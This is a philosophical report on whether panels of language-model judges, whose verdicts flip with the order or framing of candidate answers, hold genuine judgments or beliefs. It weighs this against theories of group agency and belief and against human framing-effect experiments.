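Robust group rationality requires the panel's verdict $V(f)$ under each presentation $f$ to be consistent and complete, provided the members' reports are. It applies to each verdict separately, whereas framing invariance compares two verdicts and requires $V(f) = V(g)$ whenever $f$ and $g$ are equivalent.

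The three-model panel from the start of the report satisfies the first condition and violates the second. Its agenda has only one question, whether X is better than Y, and each model must answer yes or no. Majority rule returns exactly one answer for each of the eight possible combinations of votes, so the panel is robustly rational in List and Pettit's sense, even though its answer flips with the framing.

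Framing invariance does not guarantee rationality either. A panel that faced the discursive dilemma could return the same contradictory set of verdicts however the questions were presented.

A designer also couldn't secure framing invariance by strengthening the condition on $F$ to require the same verdict however much the members' votes changed between $f$ and $g$. The members might report any combination of votes under $f$ and any other under $g$, so the rule would have to give every combination the same result. A panel that always answered "X" would meet this condition, but its members' votes would make no difference. A panel whose verdict depends on its members' votes can be invariant only if those votes are stable enough, or if their changes happen to cancel out.

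Someone might object that this treats the two verdicts too separately. A judgment is a standing attitude, and nothing relevant happened between the two prompts. If both verdicts express what the panel thinks, then the panel thinks both that X is better and that X is not better, which is inconsistent.

This is the best argument for bringing framing under collective rationality, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that each verdict expresses a judgment, which is the point in dispute. And if we combine the panel's verdicts across presentations, we have to do the same for its members. Model 2 voted for X and then for Y, so on this reading it is inconsistent too. List and Pettit require a group to be rational only when its members are, so their condition doesn't apply to a panel that includes Model 2. The objection would be stronger against a panel that changed its verdict even though each member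 was consistent across presentations.

Many operators deal with flips by running both orders and recording a tie when the results conflict. Whether the panel's judgments are then complete, as List and Pettit's condition of collective rationality requires, depends on what the tie means. If it means that neither answer is better, the panel has rejected both "X is better" and "Y is better", and its judgments are complete. If it means that the panel has no verdict, its judgments are incomplete. The second reading is often more honest, but on that reading the panel gains invariance by giving up part of collective rationality.

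### Does situational robustness cover it?

Situational robustness comes much closer to framing invariance. The evidence on whether X is better than Y consists of the question and the two answers. Swapping the answers changes the situation but not this evidence. If the panel's attitude responded only to the evidence, the swap would make no difference to that attitude.

The condition applies to particular attitudes, so a panel's average flip rate does not show whether the panel meets it. A panel might flip on only 5% of pairs, but if it flips when comparing X with Y, its apparent view that X is better is not robust to order.

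A defender of the panel can reply that a bad presentation hinders judgment but does not show that the panel has none. Pettit's robot may misjudge where an object is in certain lighting, or knock a bottle off the table while trying to set it upright. Pettit still counts it as an agent, because he requires it to be reliable only "when circumstances are normal by independent criteria". Perhaps an unlucky order is an abnormal circumstance for a panel, as bad lighting is for the robot.

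The words "by independent criteria" make this hard to maintain for candidate order. An engineer can specify normal lighting without first checking where the robot fails. We can also say in advance that a prompt is abnormal if half an answer is missing or the text is garbled. But a prompt that compares two answers in sequence has to put one first. If putting X first is abnormal because it favours X, then putting Y first is abnormal for the same reason, so neither order is normal. Calling whichever order produced the wrong verdict "abnormal" would make the panel reliable by definition.

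The defender could instead say that order always adds a bias, and that beneath the bias there is a stable preference. A balance with arms of unequal length behaves like this. It gives a different reading when the weights change sides, yet it responds to weight, and someone who weighs the objects both ways can correct for the fault. Suppose a judge's preference for X has strength $d$, and coming first adds a bonus $b$, both measured in log-odds:

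$$\ln\frac{P(X \mid X\text{ first})}{P(Y \mid X\text{ first})} = d + b, \qquad \ln\frac{P(X \mid Y\text{ first})}{P(Y \mid Y\text{ first})} = d - b$$

If the judge picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when Y comes first, the log-odds of picking X are about 2.20 and −0.85. Half their sum gives $d \approx 0.67$, so without an order bonus the judge would pick X about 66% of the time. On this model the judge leans towards X, even though its most likely vote changes with the order.

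This reply is more promising because it doesn't require treating either order as abnormal. But it requires the bonus to be roughly the same from one pair to the next. Otherwise an analyst cannot separate bias from preference using a single pair of results, because any two probabilities fit the equations for some $d$ and $b$. The reply also works better for one judge than for a panel. Three judges may each have their own preference and bias, and a majority vote discards the size of both. An analyst could estimate each $d$ and combine them, but that would be a new aggregation rule, and its result might differ from the panel's actual verdict.

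The strength of the reply also depends on the models. A robot that one odd lamp misleads is still reliable overall, but one that goes wrong in most kitchens is not. Gemma flipped on most pairs in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, so it looks like the second robot. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested look more like the first. If Pettit's threshold allows for occasional failure, a panel of such judges might well meet it for changes in order but fail it for another change, such as a different tone.

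List and Pettit's comparison with building codes suggests that the threshold could depend on where a panel is used. Some panels always receive the candidates in an order that is unrelated to quality and that nobody can influence. Others work where someone gains by influencing the order, for instance when two parties to a dispute both want to be heard first. These panels need to be much more stable, as buildings do in an earthquake zone. Two panels with the same flip rate could therefore differ in whether they are robust enough. This is acceptable in a standard of good design but odder as a condition for having a judgment, since moving a panel to a safer setting would then give it an opinion it had lacked.

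List's version of the theory further weakens the link between flips and judgments. Unlike interpretivists, List treats interpretability only as evidence that the three conditions hold. On his view, a panel whose verdicts formed no intelligible pattern might still have representational states that its verdicts expressed badly. But the panel must then contain something that could be such a state. A deliberating panel's shared record of arguments is a candidate, but a panel that only votes has no such record, and typically nothing carries over to the next question.

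### What else a panel lacks

Framing invariance would not turn a panel into a group agent. A panel that never flipped would still need goals, and the aim of finding the better answer belongs primarily to the operator who wrote the prompt. The panel does nothing to pursue that aim after returning a verdict. It does not gather more information when the answers are close, or check later whether its choice worked out. It tracks quality somewhat as the sunflower tracks the sun, responding in only one way and to a narrow range of variation.

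A group agent also has to maintain its own consistency. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit describe a straw-vote procedure in which the group takes a provisional vote on each new question and compares the result with its earlier judgments. If the two conflict, the members discuss which judgment to give up. A typical panel has no access to its earlier verdicts, so it cannot notice that it has contradicted itself. An operator who records a tie after two conflicting verdicts is noticing the contradiction for the panel. A deliberating panel comes closer, because its members read one another's reasons, but they usually look for disagreement among themselves rather than conflict between the panel's verdicts on two orderings of the same question. A designer could change that by showing the members both verdicts and asking them to resolve the conflict.

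This kind of control also makes commitments possible. Pettit holds that a group agent can make and honour commitments because it acts under the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice. Counting votes might give a panel a rudimentary voice. But if the panel recommends X today and Y tomorrow, it has no way to treat the first recommendation as binding.

Pettit adds that people who belong to a group agent must go along with it intentionally, though perhaps unwillingly. An employee who takes a job only to avoid starvation still knows that the work contributes to what the company does. A model that scores an answer by itself may have no information that other models are scoring it too. This may not count heavily against the panel, because Pettit also recognises ant colonies and beehives as agents composed of agents, although the insects act on more or less mechanical programmes.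 He requires human members to acquiesce because people are responsible for what they do in a way that insects are not. If language models are more like bees in this respect, a panel could be an agent without their acquiescence, but it would then need to be able to pursue its ends through all sorts of changes in its surroundings, as a colony can.

The remaining condition concerns where a system's organisation comes from. Pettit's 2014 discussion includes cases of external rigging, in which a system behaves as an agent would only because something outside it has arranged the behaviour. A skilled enough puppeteer can make a puppet move exactly like a person. A machine can follow a look-up tree in which its designer has stored a suitable response to every possible sequence of inputs. Both might be consistent in any situation we could test, but their consistency is the work of the puppeteer and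 the designer, so neither system is an agent in its own right.

A panel is partly like the look-up tree. With three members and two options, majority rule is a table with eight rows, which the operator filled in beforehand. But the votes come from models that read and compare the answers. A human committee's majority rule is the same table, though the committee can discuss its rule and often change it, which a panel's members usually cannot do.

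Having an outside designer is not in itself a problem for the panel. List compares the designer of an AI system to a parent, who helps shape a person but is not the agent of that person's adult actions. Outside design even spares the panel a difficulty that human groups face, because the operator decides that its members will start reasoning as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how individuals could make that decision themselves unless they were already a group agent.

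Who controls the verdict once the panel is running matters more, and framing can affect this. In the opening example, an operator could make either X or Y win by listing it first, without changing the models, the rule or the evidence. The operator lacks that control over pairs where the verdict stays the same when the order is swapped. Framing sensitivity therefore bears on group agency more directly through the demand that a system be organised from within than through robust group rationality. It is also a matter of degree, since an operator may be able to manipulate the verdict on close pairs but not on clear ones.

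Philosophers have seldom asked these questions about panels of models. List noted in 2021 that research on multi-agent systems typically studies how the agents interact, and pays less attention to whether the whole system becomes an agent. Related work has since appeared. PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the announcement of a July 2025 conference at Oxford, starts from the idea that group agency is itself a sort of artificial agency. The programme in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) includes David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy, and Kendy Hess on organisational structure as a form of AI technology. Both topics concern organisations with human members. A panel made up only of models is a harder case for List and Pettit's theory, because it has no human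 members to supply goals, memory or self-correction.

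## What do other accounts of group belief say?

On List and Pettit's theory, only a group that is an agent can have beliefs of its own. But in everyday talk, people say that the markets expect a takeover, or that a country believes a rumour, without supposing that either has a mind. Philosophers who start from such cases have proposed other conditions for group belief. These lead to different answers about the panel described at the start of this report, in which Model 1 always votes for X, Model 3 always votes for Y, and Model 2 votes for whichever answer comes first.

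### Adding up the members' beliefs

On a *summative* account, a group's belief is a sum of its members' beliefs. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, gives a simple version in which a group believes a proposition if and only if a significant percentage of its members believe it. The percentage is deliberately vague. After Britain voted 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, some people would have said that the British believed in leaving, and others that 52% was not enough.

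What the flipping panel believes depends on what Model 2 believes. If Model 2 has no view and simply favours the first slot, one member believes that X is better and one believes that Y is, so neither belief has a majority and the panel holds neither. If Model 2 does think X is better but its preference for the first slot sometimes hides this, two of the three members believe that X is better and so does the panel, even when its verdict is Y. Either way, the panel's belief stays the same when the order changes, and at least one of its two verdicts does not match that belief. List notes a similar gap in polling, where we rely on what people tell us, which may differ from what they think.

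A panel's verdict can also stay the same when its members' answers change. In a panel of three, if two members flip in opposite directions, X can win under both framings although only the third member favoured it consistently. A summativist should therefore care whether members flip, and treat a panel flip only as a sign that they have. This assumes that a single model can believe something, and the summative account includes no argument for that.

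Some summative accounts give members different weights. In one of Broncano-Berrocal's examples, the opinions of two experts in a group of ten count for five points each. If both experts believe something that the other eight members reject, the experts win by ten points to eight. An operator who gave Model 1 three votes and the others one each would get the verdict X in both orders, by at least 3–2. On a weighted account, the panel would then believe that X is better, and Model 2's flips would not change that.

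Another version requires the members to know about their shared belief. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagines that every member of the Zuni tribe believes the north is the region of force and destruction, but hides the belief because each expects the others to mock it. She suggests this casts doubt on whether the tribe itself holds the belief. Models that vote separately would not meet this requirement even if they always agreed. But Broncano-Berrocal describes a company board whose members all secretly find the chief executive obnoxious, each thinking the others like him. It still seems natural to say that the board finds him obnoxious. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that intuitions about cases cannot settle the matter on their own.

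### Joint acceptance

On Gilbert's own *joint acceptance* account, a group believes a proposition if and only if its members are jointly committed to accepting it as the group's view, whatever each of them personally believes. They take on this commitment by openly expressing their willingness to accept the proposition together. They must then act, as best they can, like a single body that accepts it.

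In one of Gilbert's examples, a Food Committee and a Library Committee have exactly the same members, all of whom think the faculty drinks too much coffee. The Food Committee believes this, but the Library Committee has no opinion because it speaks only on library matters. A group can also believe something that none of its members believe, for instance when a department agrees to regard Jane as the best candidate because the administration is most likely to approve her. According to Lackey's *Group Belief*, it is widely held that members' belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for the group's.

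On this account, a panel of independent voters has no belief about X and Y, because its members have not expressed any willingness to accept a view together. Making the panel framing-invariant would not change this, since three models that voted for X in every order and wording would still have voted separately.

For Gilbert, a group believes what its members have jointly committed to accept, even if the order of the candidates influenced their discussion beforehand. But if they agree on X and then answer Y on the group's behalf because someone has swapped the order, they are no longer acting as a single body that accepts X. Giving the same answer in both orders would therefore be part of keeping the commitment, and a group could have the belief but fail to do this.

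Critics say that joint acceptance makes belief too easy to choose. In an example from Oxford University Press's blog, the directors of an imaginary tobacco company all believe that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, but jointly accept the opposite to protect profits. On Gilbert's account, the company seems to be stating its belief when it advertises cigarettes as safe, although we would say it is lying. Schwengerer (2022) argues in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that such cases are not decisive. Others, including the philosopher K. Brad Wray, conclude that groups can accept propositions but cannot believe them.

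### Does a deliberating panel commit itself?

Models that talk to one another come closer to meeting Gilbert's condition. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model answered alone, and then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, with instructions to try to reach a consensus. A group normally counted as agreed when all three declared the same answer in the same round, using a fixed phrase that began "group consensus". All but three of the 1,244 discussions ended in agreement.

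In three of the four studies, the researchers then asked each model for a private answer. The model saw its original answer and the whole discussion, and was told it could return to its first answer, keep the group's or give a new one. When the models rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was, 417 of 447 private ratings of sabotage cases matched the group's rating exactly. When they reviewed machine-learning papers, the private ratings matched the agreed value for 82 of 100 papers. But private estimates of the number of disks in a jar moved away from the consensus, and were at least as accurate as the consensus for all 14 jars.

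The declarations of consensus look a little like open expressions of willingness to accept an answer together, but the private answers are poor evidence of joint commitment. A model may have kept the group's rating because the arguments persuaded it, or because the transcript in its prompt ended with that number. If the arguments persuaded the members, they have come to share a belief, which is what a summativist looks for. On Gilbert's account, a committed member can disagree in private, so we cannot tell from the private ratings, of which 417 matched the group's and 30 did not, whether the group had committed itself.

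A better test would ask the models to answer later on the group's behalf, in a situation that makes them more likely to depart from the agreed view, such as when the order of the candidates is reversed. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues kept the wording of each task fixed, so their results do not show whether an agreement would hold if the task were presented differently.

### Lackey and conflicting grounds

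Jennifer Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups* ties group belief back to what members believe, but asks for more than a count. On her account, a group believes a proposition if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe it; and
2. adding together the bases of those beliefs does not produce a substantively incoherent set.

The operative members are those with the authority to settle the group's view, such as a company's directors. Lackey seems to have humans in mind, but Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, suggests that algorithms might count too. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner at a conference, although probably no employee has a belief about it.

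Lackey calls a group's attitude *base fragile* when significant parts of the membership hold it on conflicting grounds. Suppose everyone in an English department believes that Sarah Peters is the best person to hire, half because they consider her highly qualified and half because they consider her highly unqualified and want to sabotage the department. Lackey denies that the department itself believes Peters is the best person to hire. New evidence of her talent would strengthen the belief for half the members and weaken it for the rest, so it is unclear how anyone could assess the department's belief or use it in planning.

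A unanimous panel can fail Lackey's test. Suppose all three models vote for X when it comes first, but two of them would vote for whichever answer came first. Lackey counts beliefs rather than votes, and perhaps only one of the models believes that X is better.

We could be more generous and treat every vote as a belief, with whatever produced the vote as its basis. If an operator shuffles the answers separately for each model, one model might see X first and favour the first slot, while another sees X last and favours the last. Both would vote for X, one in effect because earlier answers are better and the other because later answers are better. These bases conflict as badly as those in the English department. If all the models see the same order and favour the same slot, their bases don't conflict, but their shared basis would support Y equally well if X and Y swapped places.

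It is also doubtful that a position bias is a basis at all, since it may cause a vote without the model treating it as a reason. Ball, in *Critical Notice*, asks whether some group beliefs might have no bases, in which case a condition on how bases fit together may not belong in the definition.

### Does the condition exclude too much?

Nagel thinks Lackey's condition rules out genuine group beliefs. She imagines an anti-vaccination group that believes a vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half its members think the illness is serious and the vaccine is useless, while the other half think the illness is mild and may even grant that the vaccine works. Their grounds clash, but the shared belief explains much of what the group does, including whom it expels. She suggests we could call the belief irrational instead of denying that it exists, as we do when one person holds a belief for clashing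 reasons.

Broncano-Berrocal's counterexample is closer to what a panel does. Three students measure the angles of an equilateral triangle. One correctly gets 60 degrees for each angle, another misreads them all as 61, and a third gets 62 from a faulty protractor. They all conclude that the angles are equal and the triangle is equilateral. Their measurements contradict one another, yet it would be odd to deny that the group believes the triangle is equilateral. Judges that score answers often disagree in the same way. If one gives X and Y scores of 7 and 6, and another gives them 9 and 8, they disagree about every score but agree that X is better. Under a strict ban on conflicting bases, most panels of this kind would have no beliefs, whether or not their verdicts ever flip.

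This suggests that the condition should exclude only conflicts that matter to the conclusion. The students' errors do not affect the comparison between the angles, but a preference for the first slot does affect the comparison between X and Y. A milder version of Lackey's condition could therefore still exclude the panel with the shuffled orders.

Lackey's second fragility condition is closer to framing invariance. It requires that a group's belief not depend in certain ways on the situation in which the group formed it. The blog version of *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, explains this *judgment fragility* with a horse race. Most members of a group expect Cisco to win, and a minority expect Whiskey to. With the race about to start, they all agree to accept that Jasper, everyone's second choice, will win. With more time, the majority would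 have persuaded the others to back Cisco. Lackey objects that joint acceptance lets a group's belief depend on circumstances in this way.

The flipping panel is a purer case than the race, because swapping X and Y adds neither time nor evidence, whereas more time would have let the group exchange arguments. But the condition concerns the circumstances in which a group forms its view, not the aggregation rule specifically. Lackey's own two-part definition also doesn't guarantee that a group will meet the condition. Under that definition, the group's belief would change with the order if most members' beliefs did and their grounds were compatible each time.

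Pettigrew rejects the condition. He points out that people also reach different beliefs when they have to decide quickly, and we still call them beliefs. Ball is also not persuaded by Lackey's worries about both kinds of fragility. He thinks conflicting bases may affect how readily a group gives up a belief but do not determine whether the group can function as an agent.

### Polls, rules and corporate attitudes

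Pluralists reject the assumption behind these disputes that "the panel believes X is better" has only one meaning. List distinguishes aggregate attitudes from the corporate attitudes of group agents, and a panel can have the first kind without the second. An aggregate attitude is like a poll result. It is used mainly by whoever asked for it, and List would not expect it to be as coherent as an agent's beliefs.

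If the panel's verdict is a poll of its members, a flip when the question is reframed may show that the count is a bad guide to what they think, or that they have no settled view to count. It does not show that a group mind has contradicted itself, because a poll does not involve a group mind.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, widens the corporate category by arguing that rules can give a group an official belief even if it has no desires and cannot act. A panel could have such a belief if its operator stipulated that the majority verdict is the panel's view. The operator's rule would also have to specify which verdict counts when two conflict. Broncano-Berrocal adapts an example in which two Supreme Court justices each publish an opinion on the same case, but only one has the Chief Justice's authority to write for the Court, so the Court's rules make that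 justice's text the Court's opinion. An operator could similarly make a verdict official only if it stays the same when the listing order is swapped, or declare that the verdict from the first listing counts.

Pettigrew thinks statements about what a group believes are so ambiguous that we should stop making them in many contexts. A reader who learns that a panel "believes" X is better cannot tell whether all the members agreed or only most of them, or whether they voted on the overall question or on separate criteria.

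### Moen's case against group agents

A stricter critic would say that even a perfectly stable panel has no corporate beliefs. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that we should explain what groups do entirely through their members. Defenders of group agents say that this is impossible when a group adopts views that most of its members reject. Moen replies that forming consistent attitudes is not enough for group agency. He argues that a group must also control its attitudes independently of its members, and he thinks the members usually keep that control by voting strategically.

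Moen's example is a committee of three that must decide whether a junior academic gets tenure. The candidate must be both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks only a good researcher, and C thinks only a good teacher. If the committee takes a majority vote on each criterion and derives its decision from the results, it will grant tenure, although B and C oppose it. But if B and C care most about the outcome, they can vote "no" on both criteria, and the committee will refuse. The members' preferences then determine the decision, even though the procedure seemed to give the committee a mind of its own. Moen thinks deliberation has the same problem, since he regards it as strategic bargaining.

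The strategic part of this argument applies less to independent models. Moen assumes that voters know how the others are voting, but a model that judges in isolation lacks this information. On a set of connected questions, a panel of such models might therefore be better protected from strategic voting than a human committee.

That does not show that the panel comparing X and Y has judgments of its own, because the panel votes on a single question and its members' votes already explain the verdict. Framing invariance would simplify that explanation, but it would not give the panel any control over its attitudes.

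### For which accounts does invariance matter?

The table shows whether, on each account, each of three panels of independent voters believes that X is better. The answers are based on the assumptions that steady votes express beliefs, that members who flip have no view, and that members who agree do so on compatible grounds.

| Account | The verdict flips, as in the opening example | All three members vote for X in both orders | Two members flip in opposite directions and X wins both times |
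|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | No | Yes | No |
| Lackey | No | Yes | No |
| Gilbert's joint acceptance | No | No | No |
| List's corporate attitude | No | No | No |
| Pettigrew's official belief, under majority rule | Only if the order with X first is official | Yes | Yes |
| Moen | No | No | No |

Framing invariance is irrelevant here on Gilbert's, List's and Moen's accounts. Gilbert requires a joint commitment, List requires agency, and Moen requires control over one's attitudes, and these panels lack all three however steady their verdicts are. On the summative account and Lackey's, stability matters, but only in the individual members.

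The stability of the combined verdict matters in its own right only if the panel's belief is whatever its rules make official. Even then, the operator doesn't need stability. Once a rule makes the order with X first official, the panel has an official view on X and Y, even though putting Y first would still reverse its verdict.

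## Do framing effects show that people lack determinate beliefs?

Philosophers who disagree about group belief mostly assume that individual people have beliefs. People also change their answers when the same question is put differently, but few observers conclude that those people believe nothing. If people can have beliefs despite these changes, that counts against the first premise of the argument from flips, which says that any system with a judgment gives the same verdict across equivalent presentations.

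### Two classic experiments

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

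Each student saw only one version, so the researchers did not observe anyone switching. But if the two groups were alike, about 28% of all the students would have turned down the certain option in the first version, and about 22% would have turned down the gamble in the second. Even if these were entirely different students, the remaining half would have taken the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. This is hard to check directly because people who have just answered one version remember it. A language model is easier to test because an operator can put each version in a fresh prompt that doesn't include the other.

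Tversky and Kahneman gave the same 205 people two versions of a problem. In one version, a game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Before it began, players had to choose whether they would receive a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45 if they got through. The other version offered a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two options, because 80% of 25% is 20%. Yet 104 people, or 51%, gave incompatible answers. Of these, 83 chose the $30 in the two-stage version and the $45 in the other, while 21 did the reverse. Random wavering would have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction.

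The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic kept the description of the options fixed and changed how people had to respond. As Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report, they set up a game in a Las Vegas casino and offered players pairs of bets with the same expected value. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, and the other had a small chance of winning a lot. For example, players might compare these two:

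- a 10-in-12 chance of winning 9 chips, and otherwise a loss of 3
- a 3-in-12 chance of winning 91 chips, and otherwise a loss of 21

Both are worth 7 chips on average. Players first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw every bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate it. These were the results for bets with a positive expected value:

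| | Higher price on the safer bet | Higher price on the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 44 | 185 |
| Chose the riskier bet | 25 | 230 |

When players had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 81% of the time, but when they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 10% of the time. Choice and price conflicted in 43% of all comparisons, even though the 44 players were gambling with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not repeat either task to measure noise, but they argue that no reasonable error rate would explain this asymmetry. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) count such reversals as framing effects too.

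Human rates of 43% and 51% are about as high as the order-flip rates of many single judges described earlier, and much higher than those of the best 2026 judges. The comparison is loose because asking for a price instead of a choice changes the task more than swapping the order of two answers does.

The experiments also concern preferences more than factual beliefs. Students in both groups could have agreed that 200 people would live and 400 would die under the programme with the certain outcome. They differed over which programme was better. A panel's verdict that X is better than Y is also an evaluation, so the comparison with panels is fair. But a person whose evaluations shift with framing may still have steady beliefs about the facts.

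### How much inconsistency can belief tolerate?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot ascribe beliefs to people without assuming that they are broadly rational. Suppose an interpreter meets speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter can't work out what their sentences mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what their sentences mean. Davidson thought the interpreter could only begin by assuming that the speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. Even a mistaken belief requires true ones, since someone can be wrong about the shape of the earth only if enough of their other beliefs are true for the mistaken one to be about the earth.

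This requirement applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, so it allows particular inconsistencies. Davidson accepted that a person might believe both a proposition and its negation, provided that the person did not put the two together, but he denied that anyone could knowingly believe an outright contradiction. A student who would favour the certain programme under one description and the gamble under the other fits within these limits, while someone whose answers to nearly every question depended on the wording would not.

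Dennett's view also presupposes rationality, but it settles less about what a person believes in a particular case. The philosopher Stephen Stich gave him the example of a boy who sells lemonade and gives a customer the wrong change. Stich thought the boy must have a false belief somewhere, perhaps about the coins or the subtraction. Dennett replied that there may be no exact answer to what the boy believes about the transaction. Assuming that the boy is rational helps us predict most of what he does, but to explain the error we may have to look at how his mind works in detail. If we treat the disease problem in the same way, we can say that a student has no determinate view about which programme is better and still ascribe thousands of other beliefs to them.

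Stich concluded that we ascribe beliefs to people to the extent that their mental states resemble our own, not to the extent that they are rational. On this view, we understand the lemonade seller because we have made similar mistakes, and we can ascribe beliefs to people despite framing effects because we are prone to them too. Under this standard, the comparison between people and panels depends on how closely the panels' errors resemble ours. A slight preference for the first of two similar answers looks familiar, but a judge that picks the first answer almost regardless of content is harder to understand by analogy with a person who weighs two answers and errs.

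Christopher Cherniak kept a weaker rationality condition because no finite mind can be perfectly consistent. Checking 138 logically independent propositions with a truth table requires $2^{138}$ rows, or about $3.5 \times 10^{41}$. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish within the present age of the universe. Cherniak therefore required a believer to remove some, but not all, inconsistencies and draw some, but not all, appropriate inferences. Computing limits are a better explanation of why people miss remote contradictions than of how they respond to the disease problem, where one subtraction shows that saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die.

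Lisa Bortolotti goes further, as her work on delusions led her to treat rationality as something we want from beliefs rather than a requirement for an attitude to be a belief. Bergamaschi Ganapini explains in *Belief's Minimal Rationality* that philosophers who loosen the conditions in this way worry that a strict standard would leave people with too few beliefs. People often keep views that the evidence has refuted, and they sometimes act against what they sincerely say. Some of these philosophers think sincere assertion is enough to show that someone believes something.

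Bergamaschi Ganapini objects that this counts too many attitudes as beliefs. People also imagine things, assume them and accept them for some purpose. A lawyer may accept at work that a client is innocent, whatever the evidence, and ignore this assumption at home. Such attitudes can contradict one another across contexts without the lawyer being at fault. If a belief could be confined to a context in the same way, it would be hard to distinguish from acceptance. She answers that beliefs can be irrational, but they differ from these other attitudes in what happens to them when the person detects the irrationality.

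On her proposal, a flip is compatible with belief, and what matters is what a person does after discovering that the two answers conflict. The lawyer who notices the difference between work and home has nothing to correct, but someone who believed both that the client was innocent and that the client was guilty would have a problem to solve.

### Answers made during questioning

Psychologists who study preference reversals often conclude instead that many preferences do not exist until someone asks about them, and that the method of asking helps to shape them. This is called the *constructed-preference* view. Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated it in 1990 with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third, who represents the constructed-preference view, says they are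 nothing until he calls them.

The casino study suggests how the construction might work. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that when people price an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk, but not far enough, so they price the bet with the large prize too high. When people choose between two bets, the size of the prize has less influence. With bets that had a negative expected value, the same process should make people start from the amount they could lose and price the bet with the large loss too low, as the players did.

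This mechanism does not by itself show that people had no prior preference. In their original discussion, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that such shortcuts may do "an injustice" to a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that the person has such a system and that the prices express it badly. The results in the table above would look the same whether the method measured a real preference poorly or created one. Telling these apart would require further evidence about what the person valued, such as choices that stayed the same across many other methods of asking.

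People can show a framing effect even when they have a determinate preference. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions to make together, one between gains and one between losses. The most common pair of choices, picked by 73%, added up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the pair that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When another 86 people saw the two totals side by side, all of them chose the better one. People clearly prefer more money to less, but splitting the problem in two kept them from seeing that this preference applied.

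Comparing the two descriptions of the disease problem makes it obvious that they are equivalent, but not whether to take the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman say that comparison makes the better frame evident in some cases, while in others, including this one, it is unclear which preference to give up. So the case that people construct their preferences, or have no determinate ones, is much stronger for the disease problem than for the money problem.

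Even a constructed preference can become a judgment. A person who first thinks about two job candidates during an interview panel's meeting may form a view there, remember it and rely on it the next day. A judgment has to persist, but it need not have existed before the question was asked. This matters for panels of models that only vote, because usually nothing carries over from one verdict to the next.

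### Unstable opinions in surveys

In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse described a similar problem in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many gave different answers from one interview to the next, especially on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse found that the changes on this issue fitted a simple model in which some people had a firm opinion and the rest answered as if tossing a coin.

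If a share $s$ of the public has a firm opinion, the expected share who change their answer between any two interviews is

$$\frac{1-s}{2}$$

This formula does not include the time between interviews. If people had real opinions that gradually drifted, more answers should have changed over four years than over two. Converse found about as much instability over two years as over four, and he concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on the question. Political scientists came to call answers given without a real opinion *non-attitudes*.

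John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a rival explanation in 1992. They argued that most people have many considerations about an issue, some for a policy and some against it, and answer a question using whichever ones come to mind at that moment. A person's answers can therefore vary a great deal even though their considerations stay the same.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a share $q$ of someone's considerations favours a policy, three of them come to mind at random, and the person goes with the majority of the three. The probability of a "yes" is

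$$P(\text{yes}) = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.6$ this is about 65%, and two separate interviews would produce different answers about 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin-tossing. With $q = 0.9$ they would differ only about 5% of the time. An analyst who looked only at how often the answers changed might therefore mistake a person with mixed but lasting considerations for one who had never thought about the issue.

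The sampling model also explains framing effects. A question that mentions lives saved brings different considerations to mind from one that mentions deaths. If people answered at random, framing would not shift their answers in a consistent direction, so a reliable framing effect is evidence against pure non-attitudes. But even a tendency as slight as agreeing with whatever a statement asserts would be enough to produce one.

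In 2003, Larry Bartels accepted that citizens have real attitudes but doubted that these amount to definite preferences about policy. In surveys, Americans are much more likely to say that the government should "not allow" speeches against democracy than that it should "forbid" them. Respondents may have steady feelings about free speech and about threats to democracy, but he argued that such feelings do not determine a single answer and that no neutral wording would reveal the true one. If he is right, there may be no fact about what the public prefers, which is a problem for theories of democracy in which governments should follow the public's preferences.

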